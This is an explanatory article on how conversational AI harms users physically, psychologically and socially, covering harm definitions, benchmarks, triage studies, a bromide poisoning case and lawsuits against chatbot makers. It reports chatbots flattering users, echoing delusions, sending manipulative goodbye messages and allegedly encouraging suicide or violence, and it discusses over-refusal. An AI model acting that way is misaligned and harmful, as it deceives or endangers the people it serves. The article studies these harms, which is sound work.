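# Harm to users of conversational AI: physical, psychological and societal damage, and how harm avoidance is tested

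## What counts as harm to a user, and what kinds are there?

A chatbot is a computer program that people talk with to get things such as recipes, computer code, medical advice, comfort and company. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among teenagers, 12% used them for emotional support or advice. Some users have come to harm after such conversations, and researchers try to establish what part the chatbot played and whether its developer could have found the danger beforehand.

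### Chatbots, their training and their tests

The word "chatbot" refers to the conversational interface, whatever software runs beneath it. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots? (2026)* includes even rule-based programs with no language model. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of writing to produce text. The company that offers the chatbot adds its own instructions, memory, filters and screen design, so two chatbots built on the same model can behave differently. A researcher who tests only the model has not tested either chatbot.

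Developers first train a language model to predict text, repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. At this stage it will continue instructions for making a poison as readily as instructions for making soup. Developers then train it on sample conversations, some of which pair a dangerous request with a reply that declines it. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those marks and adjusts the first towards replies that the second scores highly. If the raters consistently prefer replies that withhold a lethal dose and offer a crisis line, the model becomes more likely to reply that way. Some developers use another language model, guided by written principles, to make some of the comparisons.

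This training gives the model tendencies, which can fail when a phrasing or conversation is unlike the ones it learned from. One is refusal, where the model declines the request, and another is safe completion, where it gives whatever help is safe and leaves out the dangerous part. Training can also go too far and cause over-refusal, where the model declines a request that was safe to answer. It can teach unwanted behavior too. Raters tend to like agreement, so a model may learn to flatter, and Nguyen and colleagues note that RLHF can create incentives to shape what users believe.

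To find out how well the training worked, testers use a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. A benchmark may produce thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores each reply against a written rubric.

The reliability of such a judge can be measured. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) had a judge check model replies for eight behaviours, including claims to feel emotions and promises to always agree with the user. They put each question to the judge three times and took the majority vote. All three votes matched for 86.8% of the labels. A human annotator using the same definitions then labelled a sample of 2,959 cases and agreed with the judge on 92.4% of them. The results of a held-out test were less favourable. Averaged over the eight behaviours,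 about a fifth of the judge's flags fell on replies that the annotator had passed, and the judge missed a little over a fifth of the replies that the annotator had flagged. Claims of emotion were the hardest behaviour for every detector in the study to identify. Because the study used only one annotator, nobody knows whether a second would have assigned the same labels.

### Harm as a comparison

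To say that a chatbot harmed someone is to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account: an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula. They give every outcome a number for how good it is for the person, and pick a default action to compare with. The harm is the amount by which the outcome under the default would have beaten the actual one, or zero if it would not have:

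harm = expected value of max(0, value under the default − actual value)

Benefit is the same expression with the two values swapped, so an action's average effect compared with the default is its expected benefit minus its expected harm.

Their example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80 patients in 100 survive. Survival rates alone therefore don't show that the first treatment saves 30 people who would have died and kills nobody, while the second saves 40 but kills 10 who would have recovered untreated.

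If a trial found that lonely people felt on average no different after a month of using a chatbot, the chatbot might have had no effect on anyone, or it might have helped some and harmed others by the same amount. Telling these possibilities apart requires assumptions about cause and effect that go beyond the outcome data, because nobody observes the same person both with and without the chatbot.

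Whether a reply counts as harmful also depends on what it is compared with. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the natural comparison for a medicine, and standard clinical practice for a negligent decision. For a chatbot, the candidates include no reply at all, a web search, a call to a pharmacist, or the reply a careful developer would have wanted. A vague answer to someone in crisis may look harmless compared with silence but harmful compared with competent advice. I see no neutral way to choose, so anyone who claims harm should say which comparison they are using.

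The comparison runs into trouble when the same outcome would have happened anyway. Suppose a chatbot gives someone a false drug dose that he would otherwise have found on a web page a minute later. He would have been no better off without the chatbot, yet it seems odd to say that its reply did him no harm. Philosophers have offered rival definitions because of puzzles like this, but Richens and colleagues argue that a proper causal analysis resolves them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) keeps part of the comparison but bases its definition on what caused the outcome. The two approaches agree in many cases. For example, if a self-driving car steers into a fence and injures a passenger who would have been hurt worse had it done nothing, the manoeuvre is not a harm under either approach.

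### A false dose: written, read, taken

Suppose a man with toothache asks a chatbot how many painkillers he may take in a day, and it replies with twice the safe maximum. The chatbot's behaviour is harmful as soon as it gives this figure, and a tester can mark the answer wrong by checking the package leaflet, without involving a patient.

The next step is exposure. A filter may block the reply before he sees it, or he may read it and either believe it or check the dose on the box. The outcome can also vary. He may take the tablets and damage his liver, take them and recover, or take none and lie awake worrying about the ones he took yesterday. The harm is whatever part of this leaves him worse off than he would otherwise have been. If he had already decided to take that many, the reply is still wrong, but it may have changed nothing.

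Each stage of harm needs different evidence. Researchers can use test prompts to measure how often a model writes false doses and usage records to measure how often people receive them, but they have to follow up with those people to find out who fell ill. Benchmarks measure only the first stage. A model that writes false doses half as often as another can still injure more people if it is used in an app for anxious patients and the other is used in an app for pharmacists.

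Psychological harm may not be traceable to a single error, such as a false figure. Akpinar and colleagues point out that one affectionate or flattering reply may be benign while a long run of them is not, and that the effect depends on the user's circumstances, which the developer mostly cannot see. They therefore count risky behaviours and make no claim about who has been harmed.

Nguyen and colleagues make a similar distinction for users, between how a person relies on a chatbot and what happens as a result. They studied 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, and found signs of emotional overreliance in 63.2% and observable harm in 10.5%. Because the donors were volunteers, neither figure shows how common these things are among users at large. The harm figure also excludes any harm that left no trace in the chat, such as when a man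 stops seeing his friends but never mentions it to the chatbot.

A chatbot service can harm users even when none of its replies is harmful. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users described grief, anxiety and sleep problems. The harm came from the company's decision to end the service, so no test of the model's replies would have caught it.

### Physical, psychological and societal harm

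Physical harm is damage to the body, such as a poisoning, an untreated illness or a death. Psychological harm affects how a person feels, thinks or relates to others, and ranges from brief distress to lasting dependence or a loss of contact with reality. Societal harm affects a group or the institutions it relies on, as when false claims reduce trust in elections or medicine. This division is common, but some sources add other categories. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses psychological, social and physical domains, while *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) adds economic and legal harm. *DarkPatterns-LLM* defines physical harm as giving unsafe instructions that risk injury, which in the terms used above is a behaviour rather than a harm. A model can therefore score high for "physical harm" on a benchmark even if nobody has been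 injured.

The kinds of harm overlap, and suicide is the clearest case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, withdrew from offline activities and then killed himself. If the allegation is right, psychological harm led to physical harm. A false belief can involve every kind of harm. If a chatbot persuades someone that a vaccine is dangerous, that person has been misled, may catch the disease, and may spread both the belief and the infection to others.

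Unlike the other kinds, societal harm can occur when no single user is noticeably worse off. For example, a slight slant in answers about an election might affect the result without mattering to any one reader.

### How researchers have sorted the harms

Lists of this kind predate the current worry about companionship. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues published a taxonomy of 21 risks from language models. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reproduces several of its headings, including misinformation, malicious use and the harms of human-computer interaction. The 2022 taxonomy was partly a forecast, whereas *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 1,500 documented incidents and issues. It divides harms into nine groups with 69 subdivisions, but it covers everything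 from facial recognition to data centres, so chatbots are only a small part of it.

*A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*, by Markham, Remfry and colleagues, reviews academic papers, news and technology journalism from 2024 and 2025. Its first version had 13 groups of harm. The second has 11, because "harmful ideation and dangerous advice" and "impact on work opportunities" are no longer separate groups. Both versions leave out societal harms. The remaining groups include loss of privacy, financial exploitation, overdependency, and effects on critical thinking and on real relationships. Some groups describe what happens in a conversation, such as emotional manipulation, while others describe what happens to a person, such as physical or psychological harm. The man with toothache could therefore go under false information or physical harm. The number of groups depends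 on how the reviewers divided the harms, so the change from 13 to 11 does not mean that chatbots had become safer.

In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) also began by classifying harms by outcome. They had collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that Replika users posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. Two researchers tried to code a sample under headings such as emotional harm and financial loss, but found that these missed much of the content, including manipulation, sexual harassment and what users experienced as infidelity. The team then switched to classifying what the chatbot did, and identified 13 behaviours in six categories.

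| Category | Share of harmful instances | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Unwanted sexual advances, simulated assault |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Dismissing the user's feelings, control, manipulation |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 18.7% | False facts, claims to be human |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults, prejudiced remarks |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging drug use, cheering on a suicidal remark |
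| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Implying that it watches the user |

They also sorted harms by the chatbot's role, which depends on who started the harmful exchange and how directly the chatbot took part. A chatbot that insults a user unprompted is a "perpetrator", and one that brings up drugs and encourages the user to try them is an "instigator". If the user starts it, the chatbot is a "facilitator" when it joins in or assists, and an "enabler" when it merely approves or fails to object. Giving the false painkiller dose would make the chatbot a perpetrator. If the man had said he planned to take the whole packet and the chatbot had approved, it would be an enabler. The roles help developers decide whether a chatbot needs to learn to object to harm or to stop causing it.

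The percentages deserve less weight. Users chose which screenshots to post, and people tend to post what is shocking or funny. A language model did most of the coding, and it labelled behaviour as harmful more often than people did. Harmful behaviour appeared in 29.3% of the full collection, compared with 22.7% of the 2,000 excerpts that people coded by hand. The data also end in March 2023, and the technology has changed since then. Sorting excerpts by behaviour also does not show what happened to the users. Zhang and colleagues counted harm as actual if a user reported it or reacted with anger, sadness or fear, and as potential otherwise. They left the consequences to later research.

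*From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led study, covers both what chatbots do and how it affects users. It surveyed 283 people who had lived experience of mental health problems and had felt some negative psychological effect from a chatbot. Using 290 usable accounts, it lists 19 chatbot behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 kinds of personal context. The three lists are separate, which allows for one behaviour to affect people in different ways, and that seems right. In about half of the accounts, the episode had interfered with daily life, and in 7.6% the effects lasted up to a year or more.

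The lists allow nearly 6,000 combinations, far more than 290 accounts can fill. The team recruited only people who had already had a bad experience, so the survey cannot be used to estimate how often such experiences occur. It also relies on the participants' own view of what caused their distress, with no comparison group.

Harms can also be sorted by who is hurt, and how common physical harm appears depends on whose harm is counted. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) coded 1,331 AI incidents involving children, once for harm to the child and once for harm to society. Physical and health harm to the child appears 85 times, compared with 409 for psychological harm. On the societal side, physical harm and public safety appear 298 times. This sorting leaves out the mechanism, so developers cannot tell from it which reply or feature to change.

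CDT (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, sorts harms by design choice and includes pressured selling to users who have formed an attachment. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) base their categories on complaints. They used a language model to filter 5.7 million Reddit posts and built 12 categories from the 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI. This method picked up grief over discontinued companions, which a list of bad replies would miss. However, it counts fears about AI along with injuries from it, and a check of the filter found that about 30% of the posts it had accepted did not qualify.

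No single list of harms suits every purpose. A developer who wants to change a model needs harms listed by the model's behaviour, a doctor or a court needs them listed by outcome, and a regulator will want to know who is harmed. Participants in a Stanford workshop, summarised in the Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety*, therefore asked for outcomes, mechanisms and the user's circumstances to be kept separate.

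### Users who mean harm

Some users want to hurt other people, and a chatbot can do harm by helping them. The AI Incident Database, a public register, lists an allegation that a suspect in the fatal Red Fort bombing in Delhi sought and received bomb-making guidance from ChatGPT. The entry relies on press reports that cite India's National Investigation Agency. Even if the reports are accurate, someone would still need to compare the chatbot's help with what he could have found through a search engine.

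*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examines 1,901 AI incidents, codes cases where someone used a system for its evident purpose separately from cases of misuse. The first group includes harm caused by the system's errors or design. Misuse means using a system for a purpose it was not meant for, even if it worked perfectly.

Malicious and innocent users call for different tests. A malicious user wants the dangerous text, so withholding it is a success, and a tester can judge that from one reply. Refusal benchmarks, which sort their prompts by hazard, work well for this. With an innocent user, the request is usually ordinary and the fault lies in the answer, though it may appear only after many exchanges. Refusing would often deprive the user of needed help.

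Requests about self-harm fit neither description neatly, because the user both intends the act and would be hurt by it. A refusal may keep a bomb recipe from a bomber, but someone who asks what dose would be lethal is still in danger after the chatbot refuses.

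## How can a chatbot's answers lead to physical injury?

A chatbot's answer can injure someone only through what a person does after reading it. The reader may follow unsafe advice, stay home when they need a hospital, or use the answer to hurt someone else. Doctors have documented harm from following unsafe advice in a published case. Most of the evidence for the other two comes from tests with invented patients and from lawsuits.

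### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating. After he tried to escape, the hospital detained him and gave him an antipsychotic. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Excess bromide causes bromism, a poisoning that can bring on psychosis and was common when sedatives contained bromide.

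As he recovered, the man explained that he had read about the dangers of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and had decided to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide can replace chloride. For three months he used sodium bromide he had bought online instead of salt. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after he left.

The blood test establishes that the man was poisoned, but only his own account links the poisoning to ChatGPT. His doctors never saw the conversation, and they suspect that the reply was about some other use of bromide, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer also included bromide, with a note that context matters but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's story plausible, but he seems to have decided on his experiment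 before he asked ChatGPT, so he might have found bromide without a chatbot.

*Bromine and Bromism* (2025), a commentary in Psychiatric Times, accuses the New York Post of sensationalising the case with a headline about dangerous ChatGPT advice. ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, did not dispute the account when Live Science asked for its response for the article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. A spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which users should not rely on its services for diagnosis or treatment, and added that OpenAI trains its products to suggest that users seek professional advice.

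The same answer about bromide may be correct for someone cleaning a hot tub and dangerous for someone cooking dinner. The safe answer to a question about medicine doses or household chemicals also depends on who is asking and why. A pharmacist would probably ask for those details. One case report cannot show how often chatbots fail to ask, or how often people are injured as a result.

### The Oxford trial

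Many people now consult a chatbot before they consult a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial to test whether a chatbot improves that decision. According to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, they recruited 1,298 people in Britain and gave them medical scenarios written for the study. The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* lists ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants had to say what the illness might be and what the patient should do, from treating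 it at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group could use any other aid, such as a web search. The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models directly.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | 34.5% at most | about 43% |
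| People using other aids | 47% | about 43% |

In the trial, people who used a chatbot were worse than the control group at naming the condition and no better at choosing what to do. The choice of what to do matters more for physical injury, because someone who goes to hospital with the wrong illness in mind still gets examined. The trial therefore doesn't show that chatbots made people's decisions worse than a web search would have.

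In the chat logs, participants often left out symptoms, and the models named at least one correct condition in only 65 to 73% of cases, compared with 94.9% when the models worked alone. Participants then misunderstood the replies or did not follow the right suggestion, which lowered the success rate by at least another 30 percentage points, a larger drop than the first.

Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise that saying the models do better "alone" is somewhat misleading, because the queries in that condition were probably written by people with medical expertise and experience of language models. If she is right, the trial compared skilled questioners with unskilled ones. The result would still be a concern for patients, because most of them lack those skills.

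### What a knowledge test leaves out

The Oxford team also compared their results with the models' scores on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. The models did better on the exam than with users in 26 of 30 comparisons, and an exam score above 80% sometimes corresponded to a score below 20% with users. Exam questions already contain the facts needed to answer them, whereas a patient has to work out which symptoms to mention and which parts of a long reply apply to him.

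Hua and colleagues, for example, told ChatGPT-5.5 only that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. It advised them to sit down and sip water, then listed about a dozen signs that would call for an ambulance and some common causes. It asked the questions on which the right advice depended only at the end. An examiner might find no medical error in the reply, but a dizzy person who stopped after the first paragraph would sip some water and wait, even if they had one of the signs listed later.

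Hua and colleagues' benchmark tests whether models ask for more information before giving advice. It contains 500 cases, built from real medical conversations and questions, in which the patient reveals information in stages. At each stage, the correct response is to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, a routine appointment or urgent care. The researchers tested 11 models with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When the correct response was to ask, models did so in only 33.5% of their replies. GPT-5.5 helped to write the cases and classified the replies, though people reviewed the cases. Because the patient's next message is fixed in advance, the benchmark can detect when a model fails to ask but cannot show whether a real patient would have given a useful answer.

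*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) studied people who discussed their own health questions with language models. Participants valued being asked for context, even when it delayed the answer by several turns, so user impatience is a poor reason for a chatbot to answer without asking first.

### Missed emergencies and needless alarms

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. A chatbot under-triages if it tells someone with a heart attack to see a doctor next week, and the patient may die. It over-triages if it sends someone with a cold to hospital, which wastes the patient's time and adds to the crowding that delays care for others. An overall accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two errors.

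In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 60 patient descriptions, each in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency. When the patient needed an emergency department, 51.6% of replies instead recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When home care was enough, 64.8% of replies recommended more care than the patient needed, though none sent the patient to an emergency department.

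The second figure comes from only four descriptions, two of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), with and without test results in each case. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In some of these replies, ChatGPT Health mentioned a warning sign of failing breathing and then discounted it, for instance because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It missed none of the textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, in a separate set of 128 replies. It seems to do worst with patients who are deteriorating but don't yet look desperately ill.

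The format of the test may also have affected the result. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four letters and could not ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same descriptions to six other models and varied the format. On the four emergencies, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. With the patient-style wording and a one-letter answer, the rate was 21%.

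In every free-text miss, the chatbot advised same-day care, and in many it also told the patient to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The LLM judges scored the main recommendation and ignored this conditional advice, so they put the reply in the next category down, care within 24 to 48 hours. A physician who checked a sample of replies did not think the asthma case clearly needed an emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results do not show that it handles emergencies safely, but 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often it misses them in ordinary use.

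Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real patients to fare worse than the invented ones because real patients leave things out, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that real patients can also answer follow-up questions. The Oxford participants could do that and still did badly, which supports Ramaswamy and colleagues' expectation, although the participants used much older models.

Other tests have found lower rates of under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. Each chatbot gave 50 replies to high-risk questions, and the advice was not urgent enough in 4 of ChatGPT-5.5's replies, 8 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 11 of Grok 4.1's. Over-triage rates across all the questions ranged from 5.3% to 7.3%. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*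 (2026), the chatbots rated their own confidence. They under-triaged 23 emergencies, and every available confidence rating for those errors was high, so users can't rely on a chatbot to sound unsure when it is wrong.

### Do chatbots help people get care?

Some of the same tests suggest that chatbots are more likely to send people to a doctor than to advise them against going. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 real cases that people had described in an online community, giving each model every case ten times. The best model was right 74% of the time. All the models tended to recommend more care than two physicians thought necessary, and 70% of the errors concerned patients who could have stayed at home. Every model except GPT-5 recognised both emergencies in every trial, and GPT-5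 recognised them in 35 of 40 trials.

A British pilot study, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the health service's advice line. The chatbots identified all five emergencies among the ten cases but overstated the urgency of some of the others. This study included only five emergencies and the other only two, too few to show much about how chatbots handle rare or unusual ones.

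None of these studies followed patients to a clinic, and neither did the research on delayed care. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reviews an experiment in which experts and lay people both judged only 31% of 94 ChatGPT-4.0 answers to self-diagnosis questions correct, and notes that the experiment did not measure misdiagnosis or delayed treatment. It is unknown whether chatbots, on balance, speed up or delay care.

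### When a user attacks other people

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. He wounded four others according to CNA's *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court* (2026), or six according to Gold's *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit* (2026). The man charged with the shooting pleaded not guilty. One victim's family has sued OpenAI, alleging that the accused man exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT, which helped him plan the attack and encouraged his delusions. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage harm. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of the company.

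The family makes two claims that need different evidence. If the facts were easy to find elsewhere, ChatGPT's answers may have made little difference to the planning. That would not answer the claim of encouragement, which depends on what the chatbot wrote over months of conversation. Prosecutors have reviewed the chat logs, so a court may be able to establish what it wrote, which the doctors in the bromide case could not do.

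In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia and then died by suicide. OpenAI's staff had flagged the shooter's account but had not told the police, and in April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not doing so. Families allege that the company knew of the plan eight months before the attack. In *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, Harrison Dupré (2026) counted 30 new suits over the shooting by September. The apology doesn't establish that ChatGPT contributed to the attack or that a police visit would have prevented it.

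Other suits involve a single target. In one, a woman identified as Jane Doe says that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions while he stalked her. The complaint, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), alleges that OpenAI's automated system shut his account for activity involving mass-casualty weapons and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. She reported him to OpenAI in November 2025 and says the company promised to act but didn't. Police arrested him in January. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT drew up a plan to help a North Carolina woman murder her husband. No court has tested these plaintiffs' accounts.

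### Should the company tell the police?

The argument for telling the police is that the company may be the only one to see the warning. Someone planning an attack may hide it from family and friends but describe it to a chatbot, and at Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's staff had noticed something. Staying silent might lead to several deaths, which is worse than an innocent person getting an unpleasant visit from the police after a false alarm.

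The duty to report threats can conflict with the user's confidentiality, and Kitson (2026) discusses both in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*. People confide violent thoughts that they will never act on, and some write about violence for crime novels. If they expect to be reported to the police, they may stop confiding, and the chatbot can then no longer steer them towards help.

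False alarms would also be common. Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack, and a filter always catches him but wrongly flags one harmless user in a thousand. It would then flag about a thousand innocent people for every attacker. Strangers would have to read private conversations to find the attacker among them.

Both sides could accept reporting in an extreme case, so the practical dispute is about the threshold. OpenAI says that it notifies the police when conversations suggest "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and that mental health experts help with borderline cases. A person who starts planning many months ahead might not meet the standard of imminence until it is too late. A lower threshold would catch more such people, but also many more harmless ones. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal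 judge to dismiss a suit over the Florida shooting on the grounds that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn.

A company can also act without going to the police. If Jane Doe's version of events is accurate, OpenAI could have left the man's account closed, or restricted it after she came forward, without disclosing his conversations to anyone outside the company.

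## What is known about psychological harm to users?

Psychological harm can't be confirmed with a blood test, as the man's bromism could, so researchers and courts infer it from chat logs, questionnaires and people's accounts of their own lives. In the most serious reported cases, someone died. The experiments mostly had ordinary adults talk to a chatbot for a few weeks, and they found small average effects or none. The reports and the experiments are compatible, because a trial of a thousand people may include nobody close to a crisis.

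### The reported harms and how they might happen

The most serious reports concern people who discussed suicide with a chatbot and then attempted it or died. A chatbot might contribute by describing methods, by agreeing that death is a reasonable way out, or by becoming the only confidant of someone who would otherwise have told a parent. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT influenced his son gradually. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the boy mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and raised dark existential ideas unprompted. His father counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions, but this is weak evidence because both words are common in discussions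 of Stoic philosophy. The suit also alleges that when the boy asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT carried on the conversation and romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers, which a court can check against the log.

Other users report that a chatbot strengthened a delusion (a false belief held against the evidence) or an episode of mania (a state of abnormally high energy, often with little sleep). *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which chatbots mirrored users' emotional tone and tended to echo their beliefs at the expense of the facts. If a man tells a friend that his neighbours are watching him, the friend will probably express doubt. A chatbot that agrees gives him more reason to believe it, and it is available all night, when a manic person should be asleep. Law360's *Calif. Man Says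 ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder who says that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He already had the delusions when he shared them, so the question is how much worse the chatbot made them.

Emotional reliance, in which the chatbot crowds out other people or activities, has a simpler proposed mechanism. The chatbot always answers and asks for nothing in return, so a user who feels better after talking to it learns to go back. Fang and colleagues add that dependence on Replika often involves seeing the chatbot as something with needs that the user must look after. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit in which five of six companion apps answered users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt. The messages increased engagement,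 but a user who stays longer has not necessarily become dependent.

Reliance on a chatbot may lead users to withdraw from other people. Time with the chatbot can replace time with friends, and a user who gets used to a companion that never disagrees may come to find friends tiresome. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) cites earlier work in which some users put the chatbot ahead of their real relationships. Chatbot use could also increase contact with other people, for example if a shy person rehearses a conversation with a chatbot and then has it with a colleague.

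The last kind of harm comes from losing the chatbot. Some users grieved when the companion app Soulmate closed. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, by De Freitas and colleagues, found that after Replika removed erotic role play in 2023, users felt their companion had lost its identity, and some mourned it. The proposed explanation is that users become attached to one particular personality, which a company can change overnight. Removing a model may also protect people. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which critics called overly agreeable, from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If GPT-4o was reinforcing some users' delusions, withdrawing it could have helped them and hurt others who had grown fond of it.

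### Garcia and the question of speech

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over the 14-year-old who became attached to a Character.AI persona, produced an early ruling on whether such cases can go ahead. His mother's claims included product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The company argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit proceed.

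*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) overstates the judge's ruling in its headline. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and she declined to hold, at that stage, that its output was speech. According to Tech Justice Law, a group that represented the mother, the judge also refused to dismiss Google and Character.AI's two founders from the case. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the ruling did not determine what had caused the boy's death. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury could consider that question.

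### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had urged him towards suicide and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies this. In its answer to the suit, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company questions whether the death can be attributed to any "cause" and says that Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. The misuse argument depends partly on what a company should expect, and a developer that offers a general-purpose chatbot to teenagers can foresee that some will be suicidal and will say so, even if the terms of use forbid it.

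In February 2026 a California court consolidated Raine and eleven other suits. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the allegations: ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the plaintiffs' motion, which discusses eight of the cases. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. By December the group had grown to 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. Lawyers recruit clients and publicity attracts them, so the growth in filings is a poor guide to whether harm is becoming more common.

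Two of the newer suits concern psychosis without a death. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). Because surviving plaintiffs can describe what they believed and when, and doctors can examine them, the order of events may be easier to establish than in a suicide case.

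Much of the legal argument is about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to show that a product was defective and caused the injury, but doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, as a negligence claim requires. OpenAI argues in San Francisco that ChatGPT is a service. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company also told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, let alone a defective one. The families reply that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design choice, and therefore a defect. They will have to prove causation whether ChatGPT is ruled a product or a service.

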